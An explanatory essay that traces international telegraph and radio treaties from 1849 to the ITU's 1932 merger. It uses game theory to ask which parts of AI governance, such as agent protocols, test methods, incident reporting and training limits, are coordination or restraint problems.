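# Early international telecommunications governance as a precedent for coordinating AI

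## How states came to regulate the telegraph and radio, 1849–1932

In 1865 twenty states founded the International Telegraph Union so that telegrams could cross their borders under a single set of rules. Historians often call it the first permanent international organisation, although a few narrower bodies, such as the Danube Commission of 1856, are older. Its members later added rules for the telephone, and from 1906 governments wrote separate treaties for radio. In 1932 they merged the telegraph and radio treaties and gave the organisation its present name, the International Telecommunication Union (ITU). It now has 194 member countries.

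### Telegrams at the frontier before 1865

An electric telegraph sends pulses of current along a wire. An operator at one end makes the pulses by opening and closing the circuit with a key. At the other end the pulses swing a needle or mark a strip of paper, and a second operator turns these signals back into words. In Morse code, short and long pulses (dots and dashes) stand for letters. William Cooke and Charles Wheatstone installed the first networks in England after experiments in the 1830s. Samuel Morse opened a line in the United States in 1844, and by the end of the 1840s wires joined the larger towns of several European countries.

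In most of continental Europe the state owned the telegraph lines, and a government department called the administration ran them. Each administration's system ended at the border. Even after France and the Grand Duchy of Baden agreed to cooperate, clerks had to pass telegrams between the two systems by hand. From 1852 the two states shared a telegraph station at Strasbourg, with one clerk from each side. According to ITU's *Pre-1865 International Telegraph Agreements*, the French clerk took down a telegram from Paris, wrote the text onto a special form and handed it to the Baden clerk, who translated it into German and sent it on.

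Payment was harder to arrange. A merchant in Paris who wired Vienna by way of Strasbourg paid once, at the start, but the message used the lines of France, Baden, Württemberg, Bavaria and Austria. Unless the governments had a treaty, they had no agreed rule for how much of the payment each administration should get, which country's currency to use for the accounts, or whether the rate should depend on the country or on a zone within it. The instruments could differ too, and a clerk had to pass messages between lines with incompatible apparatus even where both sides spoke the same language.

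Political divisions made these difficulties worse. Germany and Italy were still collections of smaller states. Prussia itself was split in two, so a telegram from Berlin to Prussian Westphalia had to cross another state's territory. By the end of the 1840s Prussia had signed fifteen telegraph treaties with other German states.

### From two-party treaties to three rulebooks

On 3 October 1849, Prussia and Austria signed the first agreement that ITU counts as truly international. They ran a line from Berlin to Vienna along an existing railway and put a joint station at Oderberg, on the Austrian side, where operators from both countries exchanged messages. Government telegrams went first, railway messages second and the public's last. When the line was busy, Austrian telegrams had priority on even dates and Prussian ones on odd dates.

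Nine months later, on 25 July 1850, Prussia, Austria, Bavaria and Saxony formed the Austro-German Telegraph Union at Dresden. Its rules covered only international messages, so each member could run its domestic network as it liked. The members standardised pricing and other matters, let other countries join, and agreed to meet periodically to revise the treaty because the technology kept changing. The treaty of 1865 kept most of these terms almost unchanged.

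France, Belgium, Switzerland and the Kingdom of Sardinia set up a western counterpart in Paris on 29 December 1855, with a very similar treaty. The Netherlands, Tuscany, Modena, Parma and the Papal States joined both groups, and France and Belgium had been meeting with Prussia, a member of the other group, since 1852. At their first meeting, these three states agreed to let telegraph lines cross their frontiers without a break. They also recognised every individual's right to use the international service on payment at the point of origin, and guaranteed the privacy of telegrams, but reserved ciphers for governments. They updated the agreement in Berlin in 1855 and in Brussels in June 1858. By 1861 eleven more states, including Russia and Turkey, had joined the Brussels version.

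The western union also wanted a formal merger and invited the Austro-German union to a conference at Berne in September 1858. The Austro-German members did not come, but they asked the Swiss hosts to draft a text that would suit everyone, and accepted it in 1859. The text repeated nearly all of the Brussels terms.

Europe now had three overlapping sets of telegraph rules: the Austro-German union's Stuttgart convention of 1857, the Brussels convention and the Berne convention. The rules were similar but not identical, and which ones applied to a telegram depended on its route and could change along the way. The delegates who met in Paris in 1865 therefore needed few new rules. Their job was to combine the existing conventions into one text, drawing on some sixteen years of practice.

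### Paris, 1865

Napoleon III, the French emperor, invited governments to the International Telegraph Conference, which opened on 1 March 1865 under his foreign minister, Édouard Drouyn de Lhuys. ITU's *The 1865 International Telegraph Conference* lists twenty participating states, seven of which were German kingdoms, duchies or cities that no longer exist as states. The Russian and Ottoman empires took part, but Britain, where private companies ran the telegraphs, did not.

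The diplomats handed the drafting to a committee of "special delegates", most of whom headed their countries' telegraph administrations. The committee met sixteen times between 4 March and 11 April, with one vote per delegation, and the full conference received its draft on 13 April. The twenty states signed the treaty on 17 May, and it came into force on 1 January 1866. It consisted of a convention, which set out the members' lasting obligations, and regulations, which contained the detailed operating rules that members expected to revise more often.

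Three of the decisions dealt with the problems at the borders. Each country would charge one rate for its whole territory, with exceptions for part of Prussia and the remotest regions of Russia and Turkey. A table of charges in French francs replaced the mixture of currencies and made telegrams considerably cheaper. The regulations also required Morse code and Morse instruments, which the ITU describes as a rare case of it prescribing particular equipment. The signatories remained free to act as they chose on anything that did not concern the international service as a whole.

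*The Micro-politics of International Commissions* (2025), a chapter on the special delegates and their careers, traces several different political and commercial reasons for wanting the treaty. France was expanding in South-East Asia and needed lines eastward through other empires. It had at first meant to leave Austria out, but the Swiss changed its mind by pointing out that the Austrian network gave access to the East. The Swiss government told its delegates to bring as many international telegrams as possible across Swiss territory, because Switzerland collected a transit charge on each one. Prussia and Austria were competing to lead Germany. Because the text covered only cables, tariffs and procedures, all of them could sign it without taking a position on any of these matters.

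The delegates' expertise was also uneven. The committee's chairman, the Viscount de Vougy, was a former army officer who owed his post partly to a cousin. A hostile newspaper critic wrote that he understood nothing of telegraphy and could not have worked the apparatus, yet the French network nearly doubled in length under him. The Austrian delegate, Karl Brunner von Wattenwyl, was better known for studying grasshoppers and crickets than as a telegraph director.

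Drouyn de Lhuys told the delegates that they had met as "a veritable Peace Congress", because war often results from misunderstanding, which the telegraph would remove. When Prussia and Austria went to war in 1866, Prussia's special delegate, Franz von Chauvin, commanded its army's battlefield telegraphs. The telegraph union did not prevent the war, but it survived, and its members met again in Vienna in 1868.

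ITU also credits the conference with harmonising rules, charges and technology across all of Europe for the first time, which is somewhat generous given that Britain had not signed. Balbi and Fickers, in *The ITU as Actor, Arena, and Antenna of Techno-Diplomacy*, warn that ITU's commemorative histories often put self-celebration ahead of objectivity. The dates and treaty terms in these histories are reliable enough, but their judgements of ITU's achievements need more care.

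### Vienna and St Petersburg

Members meeting in Vienna in 1868 gave the union a permanent office, the Berne Bureau. It began work in Switzerland in 1869, according to ITU's *Foundations for international cooperation and communications*. Its task was to collect information from the members and circulate it among them, and it had no power over them.

The St Petersburg conference of 1875 produced a version of the convention that, according to ITU, members did not revise until 1932. They also decided there that only special delegates would hold future conferences, which made these meetings of officials and experts rather than ambassadors. Under this arrangement, they adopted the first international telephone rules in 1885. When radio arrived, governments already had a treaty, an office and regular conferences.

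### How early radio worked, and why stations interfered

A rapidly alternating current in an aerial gives off electromagnetic waves, which travel at the speed of light and need no wire. James Clerk Maxwell worked out the theory, and Heinrich Hertz confirmed it by experiment. In 1890 Édouard Branly showed that a tube of loose metal filings conducts electricity when such waves reach it, so the tube could serve as a detector. Alexander Popov and Guglielmo Marconi built working apparatus in the mid-1890s. Operators still sent Morse code, and contemporaries called the technology "wireless telegraphy".

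Every radio wave has a frequency, the number of oscillations per second, and a corresponding wavelength. The higher the one, the shorter the other. The delegates at Washington in 1927 wrote the conversion into their rules, with frequency in kilocycles (thousands of oscillations) per second:

wavelength in metres = 300,000 ÷ frequency in kilocycles per second

A wave of 600 metres has a frequency of 500 kilocycles, and a wave of 300 metres has a frequency of 1,000 kilocycles. A receiver tuned to one frequency responds strongly to it and weakly to others, so two pairs of stations can operate in the same area at the same time on different frequencies.

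Early radio transmitters produced their waves from electric sparks. Each spark set off a short train of oscillations, called a damped wave, that swelled and then died away. A short burst spreads over a range of frequencies. Roughly, one lasting *T* seconds covers a band about 1/*T* cycles per second wide. A burst that fades within a fiftieth of a millisecond therefore covers some 50 kilocycles per second, and receivers tuned well above or below the transmitter's frequency pick it up. A 1927 account of the rules, held by the National Library of New Zealand, gives this breadth as the reason for phasing out spark transmitters. Later transmitters produced a steady oscillation, called a continuous wave, which occupies a much narrower band.

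Unlike telegraph lines, which keep messages inside a wire, radio stations within range of one another share the same space, and in the early years they regularly drowned each other out. In ITU's *Preliminary Conference at Berlin on Wireless Telegraphy* (1903), an English translation of the minutes, Reinhold Sydow of the German postal department told delegates that no system then in practical use let two stations within reach of each other exchange messages with a third and fourth without disrupting each other's work. Luigi Solari, an Italian naval officer, added that only a small number of independent "tunes" were available.

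Ships were the main users of radio because they had no alternative. On land and between continents, wires and submarine cables worked better. The French delegate, Bordelongue, said it was false that radio could replace cables commercially. But before radio, a ship at sea could not communicate with anyone until it came within sight. With radio, it could announce its arrival so that merchants could prepare for the cargo, and it could call for help over hundreds of kilometres instead of hoping that another vessel would pass. Ships also moved between jurisdictions, and their signals reached several countries at once, so no single government could decide who should transmit on which wavelength.

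### The radio conferences, 1903 to 1927

The German government called the first meeting on radio, at Berlin in August 1903. Nine delegations attended and signed a protocol of principles for their governments to consider, rather than a treaty. Howeth's *History of Communications-Electronics in the United States Navy* (1963) reprints the protocol. Its central proposal was intercommunication, the duty of a station to exchange messages with any other station, regardless of the make of its equipment. It also proposed priority for distress calls. Britain and Italy, which had ties to Marconi's company and its exclusive system, entered reservations.

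The same proposals became binding at the next Berlin conference, held from 3 October to 3 November 1906. The delegates worked through 101 amendments, according to the American ambassador (Tower, 1906, *Ambassador Tower to the Secretary of State*). The convention's text appears in the U.S. Navy Department's *International Wireless Telegraph Convention* (1907). Twenty-seven governments accepted a duty to exchange messages between ship and shore, with some exemptions allowed, and 21 of them signed a further agreement extending it to messages between ships. The governments set aside wavelengths of 300 and 600 metres for public traffic and adopted the distress signal of three dots, three dashes and three dots, now known as SOS. They also incorporated much of the St Petersburg telegraph convention by reference. The treaty came into force on 1 July 1908.

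The 1906 rules generally required coast stations, but not ships, to operate around the clock, according to Hersey's (2012) summary for the US Coast Guard. Delegates took up that gap at a London conference that opened on 4 June 1912, seven weeks after the *Titanic* sank, and closed on 5 July. ITU's *International Radiotelegraph Conference (London, 1912)* reports 45 participating countries and describes their recognition of intercommunication as absolute. The new regulations, available in English as ITU's *Detailed Service Regulations appended to the International Radiotelegraph Convention (London, 1912)* (1913), introduced compulsory listening watches and emergency transmitters for certain classes of ship. They made 600 metres the normal wave for ships and banned the crudest spark sets, which discharged directly into the aerial, except for distress calls and at some very small stations.

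War and its aftermath put off the next general radio conference for fifteen years, during which broadcasting began. TIME reported in 1927 that rules from the Morse code era still governed equipment that could carry speech and pictures. Gorman, in *International Radiotelegraph Conference*, writes that by the mid-1920s mutual interference threatened to destroy the new radio industry. Private firms wanted regulation as much as governments did.

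The Washington conference ran from 4 October to 25 November 1927. *The International Radiotelegraph Conference of Washington* (1928), by a technical adviser to the American delegation, puts the number of signatory governments at 78, a figure that includes many colonies signing separately. They agreed to divide the radio spectrum by use. The table in ITU's *General Regulations annexed to the International Radiotelegraph Convention (Washington, 1927)* (1928) runs up to 60,000 kilocycles and assigns bands to services such as broadcasting, ships, aircraft, fixed stations and amateurs. Radio beacons received the band from 285 to 315 kilocycles, and 500 kilocycles, the old 600-metre wave, became the international frequency for calling and distress. A government could still assign a station any frequency if this caused no interference to another country's service, but it agreed to follow the table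 for stations likely to cause interference abroad. The delegates also agreed to phase out spark transmission. They barred new land stations from using it, gave existing ones until 1935, and allowed only low-powered sets from 1940. A newspaper report of the signing, Papers Past's *Radio Convention*, gave January 1929 as the date the treaty would take effect.

In the same decade, governments set up three international consultative committees, for the telephone, the telegraph and radio, in which engineers studied technical questions between conferences. ITU's *Advancing innovation and technical standards* notes that companies and scientific bodies could join the committees.

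### The merger at Madrid

By then the telegraph and radio treaties covered much of the same ground. Delegates at the Paris telegraph conference of 1925 had suggested combining them, and the Washington conference passed a resolution asking governments to study the idea. The telegraph and radio conferences both opened in Madrid on 3 September 1932, according to ITU's *50th Anniversary of the Madrid Conferences*, and in December delegates signed a single International Telecommunication Convention. Sources differ on the date of signing. UK Parliament's *Convention concerning International Telecommunications* gives 9 December, while ITU gives 10 December. The new treaty defined "telecommunication" as any telegraphic or telephonic communication of signs, signals, writing, images or sounds, by wire, by radio or by visual signal, so the term could cover technologies not yet invented. The convention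 and the union's new name took effect on 1 January 1934.

### Why the history comes up in discussions of AI

An AI model is a program whose behaviour depends on a very large set of numbers, called parameters or weights, that its maker adjusts during training. Training the most capable models takes enormous computing power, supplied by data centres full of specialised chips, and the companies that do it are called frontier developers. Some companies release models with open weights, which means that anyone can download the parameters and the company cannot later withdraw them. People who want governments to coordinate over AI look back to the telegraph and radio because rival states agreed on rules for those technologies while they were still changing, even though they crossed borders and both private companies and armed forces had a stake in them. ITU calls the early rules "a durable model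 for managing cross-border communication" and considers the principle crucial for today's digital networks. Governing AI may require something other than connecting networks, and how useful the precedent is depends on what states would ask one another to do.

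## Two kinds of cooperation problem: agreeing on a rule and holding back

The states that chose Morse instruments in 1865 had little to gain by secretly using something else on their international lines. But a party to an agreement not to train a dangerous AI model might gain by breaking it while everyone else complied. Game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, treats these as different problems, and an agreement that solves one can fail completely at the other.

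### Choosing a telegraph apparatus

Suppose two neighbouring states want to join their telegraph lines. State A uses Morse instruments and state B uses needle instruments. Unless both use the same kind, clerks at the frontier have to pass on every telegram by hand. Both want to avoid that, but each would prefer the other to pay for new equipment. The payoffs below are invented, and only their order matters. A's payoff comes first in each cell.

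| | B uses Morse | B uses needle |
|---|---|---|
| A uses Morse | 3, 2 | 0, 0 |
| A uses needle | 0, 0 | 2, 3 |

This is a coordination problem because all parties gain from following the same rule, and none gains by leaving it once it is settled. If they settle on Morse, B gets 2. It would have preferred the 3 it gets when both use needles, but if it goes back to needles alone, it gets 0. Game theorists call an outcome a Nash equilibrium if no party can do better by changing only its own choice. The table has two, one for each instrument.

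The agreement is therefore largely self-enforcing. A state that leaves is worse off immediately, before anyone decides to punish it. It also cannot leave in secret, because the clerks at the other end of the line would notice with the first telegram.

Reaching the agreement can still take a long time, since B may hold out for needles. B may also threaten to leave later, or actually leave for a while, hoping that A will follow. The payoffs can also change if someone invents a much better instrument. A state may then prefer using it alone to using the old one with everybody else, and the members will have to negotiate again.

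### Agreeing to hold back

Now suppose the two states agree not to do something that would benefit each of them, such as enlarging an arsenal or training an AI model above a certain level of capability.

| | B holds back | B breaks the agreement |
|---|---|---|
| A holds back | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| A breaks the agreement | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

If B holds back, A gets 3 by doing the same and 4 by breaking the agreement. If B breaks it, A gets 0 by holding back and 1 by breaking it too. So A does better by breaking the agreement whatever B does, and the same is true of B. Both end up with 1 when they could have had 3. This is a restraint problem, which game theorists call the prisoner's dilemma, and signing a treaty does not change these payoffs.

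Repeated dealings can help. Suppose the two states face the same choice every period, with no fixed end, and each holds back until it finds that the other has broken the agreement, then breaks it in every period after that. Let *d*, between 0 and 1, be the weight a state puts on the next period compared with the present one. *d* is low if the state is impatient or doubts that the dealings will last. Let *k* be the number of periods a state can break the agreement before the other finds out and responds.

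A state that keeps the agreement gets 3 in every period, which is worth

3 + 3*d* + 3*d*² + … = 3/(1 − *d*)

A state that breaks it gets 4 for *k* periods and 1 in every period after that:

4(1 − *d*^*k*)/(1 − *d*) + *d*^*k*/(1 − *d*)

Multiplying both by (1 − *d*) shows that keeping the agreement is at least as good when

3 ≥ 4 − 3*d*^*k*, or *d*^*k* ≥ 1/3

When a state decides whether to cheat, *d*^*k* is the weight it puts on the period when retaliation starts. That period has to matter at least a third as much as the present. If the other side finds a breach after one period, *d* must be at least about 0.33. The threshold rises to about 0.76 if detection takes four periods and about 0.91 if it takes twelve. A bigger temptation to cheat also raises the threshold. If the payoff for being the only one to break the agreement were 10 instead of 4, *d* would have to be at least 0.78 even with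 a delay of one period.

This assumes that a state caught cheating drops back to 1. Suppose instead that its early breach gives it a lasting lead, so that it gets *L* in every later period, whatever the other side does. The condition becomes *d*^*k* ≥ 1/(4 − *L*). For *L* = 2 the threshold for *d*^*k* is one half. For *L* = 3 it is 1, which no state can meet if it discounts the future at all. Above 3, patience makes cheating more attractive, because a patient state puts more value on a lasting lead. Detecting the breach then helps only if the other side can still catch up or stop the cheat from using its lead.

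### Coordination, collaboration and power

The political scientist Arthur Stein applied this distinction to international agreements in a chapter of *Why Nations Cooperate* (1990) that was first published in 1982. Stein calls the telegraph kind of problem a dilemma of common aversions. The parties want to avoid the same outcome, though they may disagree about how. They need to coordinate, and a convention is often enough, such as a common railway gauge or the rule that air traffic control centres must always have English-speakers on duty.

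In a dilemma of common interests, the parties all want an outcome that each is tempted to abandon. They need what Stein calls collaboration, which is more formal than coordination. The agreement has to define cheating and allow each party to spot it immediately. Stein's examples are the American-Soviet agreements limiting strategic arms and the International Coffee Agreement, which divided up a market among producers. The danger under a collaboration agreement is secret cheating, whereas a member that leaves a coordination agreement does so openly, usually to push the others towards a different rule.

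Stein also doubts that repeated dealings alone will produce restraint between states. States can disappear, so their leaders cannot count on those dealings continuing. The stakes are also often so high that leaders break an agreement first for fear of being exploited. In the terms used above, *d* is low and the payoff for being the only one to hold back may be far worse than 0.

In *Global Communications and National Power* (1991), Stephen Krasner argued that research on international cooperation had paid too much attention to cheating and too little to power. In telecommunications, states mostly agreed that they wanted a rule and fought over which one. The Pareto frontier is the set of outcomes where nobody can gain without someone else losing. In the apparatus table, it consists of the two cells in which the instruments match. Krasner claimed that which point on the frontier states choose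 depends more on their relative power than on the design of institutions. Where power was very unequal and states disagreed on basic principles, as with international broadcasting and observation of the Earth by satellite, they had no common rules and powerful states did as they pleased.

But Krasner was writing mainly about later disputes. He describes the allocation of radio frequencies before the 1970s, and telecommunications before the 1980s, as pure coordination with little conflict. This seems to understate the conflict in the early years. The British and Italian reservations of 1903 and Switzerland's interest in transit charges in 1865 both concerned who would gain from the rules. Krasner's explanation may fit early radio better than his dates suggest.

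A more basic objection is that most agreements involve both problems. *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation* (Fearon 1998) argues that states first have to bargain over which of many possible deals to accept, and then have to enforce the one they choose. Air traffic guidelines are one of the few agreements that need little enforcement. Fearon also points out that a high *d* makes restraint easier to sustain but gives states a reason to hold out for better terms, since they will have to live with those terms for a long time. A treaty limiting AI training could therefore fail before anyone had a chance to cheat, because governments could not agree on where to set the limit.

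Fearon's objection is a good reason not to label a whole treaty as one kind of problem or the other. Analysts can still ask, for each task in an agreement, what each party would gain by breaking the rule once everyone had accepted it.

### Apparatus, tariffs and interference

The choice of telegraph apparatus comes closest to pure coordination among the main tasks in the early agreements. Tariffs are more mixed. Agreeing to keep accounts in francs and to charge one rate per country was coordination, since any common system was better than the confusion before it, but countries had to bargain over how much each should get.

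Administrations also had some temptation to overcharge. Someone sending a telegram across five countries cared only about the total price, so each administration could gain by raising its own share while the others kept theirs low. If they all did so, people would send fewer telegrams and every administration might lose. But neighbouring administrations would almost certainly see a higher charge in the accounts, and they could often send the traffic by another route. The delay *k* was short, and overcharging for a few months gave nobody a permanent advantage.

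Radio interference is a different kind of problem depending on how crowded the spectrum is. When there is plenty of room, two stations only need to use different frequencies, and neither cares much which one it gets. Stein's example is the later registration system, in which governments claimed and registered free frequencies and others mostly left them alone. But as more countries wanted to broadcast, some without a frequency came to prefer a jammed signal to none, hoping the other station would give up.

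*The constant gardener* notes that under the 1927 rules, reporting a frequency informally gave its first user a vested right to it. Countries that did not follow the rules found it harder to negotiate with those that did. The arrangement kept stations apart, but it also favoured the states that had built theirs first, the kind of outcome Krasner's argument would predict.

Interference was a restraint problem in another way. An operator who turned up the power got a message through, and one who kept using an old spark transmitter saved the price of a new set, but both made noise for nearby stations. If everyone did the same, nobody could hear anything. Stein describes the overuse of common pasture in these terms. Each user would most like to be the only user, then to share with restraint, then to share without restraint, and would least like to be restrained alone. These preferences follow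 the same order as the payoffs 4, 3, 1 and 0.

Even so, this was one of the easier restraint problems. Other operators could hear a breach as soon as it began, although identifying the station might take longer. The harm stopped when the station went off the air, and a station that used excessive power for a year did not gain a permanent lead over others. Military rivalry was harder, because a navy might want to drown out an enemy's signals.

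### Sorting the tasks in AI

Proposals for international cooperation on AI cover very different tasks. *GT-HarmBench (2026)*, a set of scenarios for testing how language models behave in risky situations, treats standard-setting as a coordination game and races for capability as a prisoner's dilemma. It places the adoption of safe practices in between, as a "stag hunt", in which everyone does best by being careful together but nobody wants to be careful alone. These labels are assumptions used to build the scenarios, and several real tasks have parts that fit different labels.

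Protocols between AI agents are the closest equivalent to a common telegraph instrument. An agent is a program that uses a model to carry out a task over many steps. Agents from different companies need a shared format to identify themselves to each other, pass on requests or make payments. A company that insists on a private format cuts its agents off from the rest. Companies will argue over whose format to use, and one with enough customers of its own may not mind being cut off, but no company would gain by secretly departing from the agreed format.

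Choosing a shared test method is also a coordination problem. If developers and governments all measure a model's ability to break into computer networks in the same way, they can compare their results. But once a regulator or a customer acts on those results, a developer can gain by training its model on the test questions or leaving out a bad score. Testing honestly is therefore a restraint problem, even after everyone has agreed on the method.

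Incident reporting also involves both kinds of problem. Everyone benefits from using one form and one set of definitions. But a company that reports its own accident risks lawsuits and bad publicity, while most of the benefit goes to others, who learn how to avoid the same failure, so each company would like the rest to report while it keeps quiet. A company may be able to hide an incident for years, which makes *k* large. But hiding one does not usually give it a lasting lead over its competitors, so later penalties could still deter it.

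Once the parties agree on a threshold, limiting dangerous AI training is a restraint problem. The threat of later retaliation works worst when breaches are hard to detect and when their gains last. Training takes place inside data centres, where a rival cannot simply listen in, and more capable models speed up research on their successors, so a short breach could produce a lasting lead.

Protecting model weights is harder to classify. A developer already has a reason to guard a model that was expensive to make. But it would bear only part of the harm if thieves misused the model, and strict security slows down its staff, so competing developers may all protect their weights less than they would if they could hold each other to a stricter standard. An agreement between governments not to steal weights would be a restraint problem, and one theft could defeat its purpose because whoever has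 copied the weights can keep them. Releasing weights openly is just as irreversible, so if a company broke an agreement not to release a certain model, retaliation would not undo the release.

### Formal models of AI races

One of the simplest models of an AI race appears in *Some Simple Economics of AGI (2026)*. Two competing economies each try to maximise

security = own capability − *ψ* × rival's capability

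where *ψ* is a positive number that measures how strong the rivalry is. Work on safety slows the growth of capability, so a side that pauses to make its systems safer loses ground. In equilibrium both cut safety to the lowest workable level. But the formula contains no term for the damage a catastrophe would do, so neither side has any reason to slow down. The model shows where a race leads if governments care only about relative power, and leaves open whether they do.

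*Humans Are More Diverse (2026)* uses a game that does include a risk of disaster. Two companies choose between safe and unsafe development in each round, and unsafe development always earns more in that round. From the fifth round on, the race has a one-in-five chance of ending after each round, so it lasts nine rounds on average. Whichever company has made more progress by the end wins a prize of 100. Every unsafe choice adds to a company's risk of disaster, but that risk applies only to the company in front. Because progress accumulates, an early unsafe choice can decide who wins even if the other company responds in the next round.

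In September 2026 Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, called for slower development so that safety research could catch up, and the heads of several rival companies supported the idea. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, the economists Fudenberg and Koh (2026) examine when profit-maximising firms would keep to such a pace without being forced to. Their model has two firms, each able to develop at any speed from 0 to 1, and a safety threshold that moves forward at a fixed speed *g*, slower than the firms' top speed. When the more advanced firm goes beyond the threshold, both face a risk of disaster that would end all their profits. A firm's profit grows with its own capability at rate *α* and shrinks with its rival's at the lower rate *β*.

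The result depends on a measure of risk that Fudenberg and Koh call the effective hazard. If it is below (1 − *g*)(*α* − *β*), firms that start level at the threshold cannot sustain a safe pace in the basic model. If it is above (1 − *g*)*α*, pacing is an equilibrium and racing at full speed in all circumstances is not. Between the two values, both are equilibria. With *g* = 1/2, *α* = 2 and *β* = 1, the cut-offs are 0.5 and 1.

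In the basic model, each firm can see what the other is doing. Fudenberg and Koh then add a delay, during which a firm can develop a model internally before its rival learns of it. At intermediate levels of risk, and provided the hazard stays below a ceiling, firms can sustain pacing only if this delay is short enough. A firm that races unseen for a time *L* builds up a lead of *L*(1 − *g*) and keeps it even after its rival starts racing. So a permanent lead need not ruin an agreement if the other side finds the breach while the lead is still small. This corrects the simpler calculation above, which treated the size of the lead as fixed. Fudenberg and Koh suggest placing outside evaluators inside companies to shorten the delay. But if the effective hazard is high enough, firms can sustain pacing whatever the delay, because racing is too dangerous to be worth it.

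The model takes progress in safety as given, and it counts only the firms' own losses. Fudenberg and Koh note that including harm to the public would make pacing easier to sustain. They think the results might also apply to competition between the United States and China, but they modelled firms, and a government may value a lead for reasons other than profit.

In *Agreements Have a Clock*, Gan (2026) models two countries, one six months behind the other. Both agree to pause capability work but continue safety research. The payoffs are 3.2 for a successful secret advance, 2.5 for mutual restraint, 1.0 for an open race and 0.6 for waiting while the other side advances. A country that detects a breach in time can start racing again, which returns both to 1.0. If it detects the breach too late, the country that cheated keeps the full 3.2.

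Here restraint depends on the chance of catching a breach in time rather than on repeated punishment. By the same reasoning, with the payoffs of 4, 3, 1 and 0, a cheat who is caught with probability *p* expects 4 − 3*p*, so holding back, which yields 3, is at least as good if *p* is one third or more. With Gan's payoffs the threshold is 32 per cent. That is surprisingly low, but it is only enough to make cheating unattractive on average. At that level, 68 per cent of attempted breaches would still succeed, and a government that feared the consequences would want a much higher chance of detection.

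Gan's main point is that the time available to respond shrinks during a pause. In the model, computing power keeps doubling every six months even when nobody is using it to build stronger models. The country that is behind would need 12 months to catch up in secret at the start of the pause, 8.6 months after one year, and 5.7 months after two. As this period gets shorter, both sides need more monitoring. With these numbers, Gan finds that the agreement can last until month 18.9, when enough monitoring starts to cost more than each side gains from the pause. Halving the cost of monitoring extends this to month 31.8, while doubling it means the agreement cannot work at all.

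These dates are not forecasts, because the payoffs are illustrative and Gan says that no evidence guides some of the values behind them. In the model, being overtaken even temporarily is also a decisive loss. In Gan's example, a follower that cheats from the start overtakes the paused leader, but the leader then resumes work and still reaches the most advanced level of AI first. If only finishing first mattered, the follower's cheating would not be decisive. The general warning that inspections fast enough at the start of a pause may be too slow later is more convincing than the particular months.

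### Whether the race is itself a coordination problem

Some writers reject the assumption that a country gains by racing while its rival holds back. If an uncontrolled AI would be a disaster for everyone, including the country that built it, winning may be worth less than a joint pause. Suppose this danger reduces the payoff in the restraint table for breaking the agreement alone from 4 to 2. If the other side holds back, a state now gets 3 by holding back too and only 2 by breaking the agreement. If the other side breaks it, the state still prefers to break it too. Mutual restraint is therefore now an equilibrium, although the race remains one as well.

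*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) develops this objection for superintelligence, meaning AI that greatly exceeds human performance in nearly all economically relevant areas. In the paper's model, two states choose whether to race or pause, and racing carries a 15 per cent risk of catastrophe, a figure based on surveys of experts. The outcome also depends on how far ahead one state is, how much the winner gains over the loser, how uncertain the technology is, and how bad a loss of control would be compared with the value of winning safely.

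Roussel and colleagues find four possible situations. If states think losing control would be very harmful, each pauses whatever the other does. If they think it would do little harm, both race, especially when they are nearly level. In between is a situation the paper calls "Trust", where both prefer a joint pause but each fears being the only one to stop. In the fourth, "Subversion", the state ahead pauses and the one behind races to overtake it. A smaller advantage for the winner makes a stable pause more likely.

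Fudenberg and Koh's middle range gives the objection some support, since racing and pacing are both equilibria there. It also shows why a leader may not want to slow down first. In one of their examples, a firm slightly ahead gets a payoff of 0.3396 if it slows down while its rival races, and 0.3448 if it races. That small difference is enough to make the leader race, even though both firms could have done better by pacing together.

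A trust problem of this kind is still harder than choosing a telegraph instrument. With the payoff of 2 for breaking the agreement alone, a state should hold back only if it thinks there is at least an even chance that the other will too, and it cannot find that out by sending a test message. Stein makes a similar point about assurance games, in which the parties agree on the best outcome and need only be sure of each other's intentions. Treaties on extraditing criminals provide that kind of assurance. For AI, governments would still need inspections, but mainly to reassure each other, and missing an occasional violation would matter less than when everyone wants to cheat.

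Which problem governments face therefore depends partly on what they believe about the danger. Roussel and colleagues argue that concern is growing, citing statements by leading researchers and opinion polls, including one in which 64 per cent of Americans said that nobody should develop superintelligence until it is demonstrably safe and controllable. Such statements and polls are fairly weak evidence of how a government would weigh the risk against losing to a rival, and Roussel and colleagues consider the room for a moratorium limited at present. Rival governments also have to share the belief that the danger is great enough to stop, because if only the leading country holds it, that country may pause while the other keeps going.

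## Who could be a member and who could vote

In practice, the founders of the telegraph union required applicants to run a telegraph service, but not to be sovereign states. This rule let in colonies and dependent territories but kept Britain out for almost six years.

### Members without sovereignty

A member of the telegraph union promised to accept other members' telegrams, carry them over its lines, charge the agreed rates and settle its accounts. Only a body that ran a telegraph network could keep those promises, and a colonial telegraph office could do so just as well as a ministry in a European capital. The union therefore dealt with telegraph administrations, of which an empire could have several.

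At telegraph conferences, members that were weak or not fully sovereign each had one vote, the same as France. Persia, which joined in 1869, was independent but weak, though Britain needed its cooperation because an important land line to India crossed its territory. Egypt was formally an Ottoman province when it joined in 1876. Bulgaria joined in 1880 as a two-year-old principality that owed allegiance to the Ottoman sultan, and it did not declare independence until 1908. Tunis belonged to the union as a French protectorate. Japan joined in 1879 and Siam in 1883, when treaties with Western powers still stopped both from trying most Western residents in their own courts.

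ITU's current list of members shows only part of this history. It dates Tunisia's entry to 1956, the year it became independent, but New Zealand's to 1878, Ceylon's to 1897 and Iceland's to 1906, when each was under foreign rule.

### Britain's late entry

Private companies owned Britain's inland telegraphs, so the country had no administration that could carry out the union's rules. Parliament passed acts in 1868 and 1869 to buy out the companies, and the Post Office took over their lines early in 1870.

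Accounts differ on whether Britain joined in 1871 or 1872. ITU's list gives 24 February 1871, which is the better date. The 1872 date probably comes from the Rome conference, which ran from December 1871 to January 1872 and was the first that Britain attended as a full member.

British India's entry is harder to date. That list gives it the same date as Britain, but the Indian government counts its membership from 1869, and delegates for British India had already taken part in the Vienna conference of 1868. India's telegraphs were a government service, so the colony could join the union before Britain did.

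### Why the United States joined for radio only

Private companies also ran the American telegraphs, and Congress never bought them out. The United States never joined the telegraph union. The ITU nevertheless lists the country as a member from 1 July 1908, the day the Berlin radio convention came into force. The United States had not yet joined that convention either. Four American delegates signed it in November 1906, but the Senate did not consent to it until April 1912, after the hosts of that year's London conference had withdrawn their invitation to the United States.

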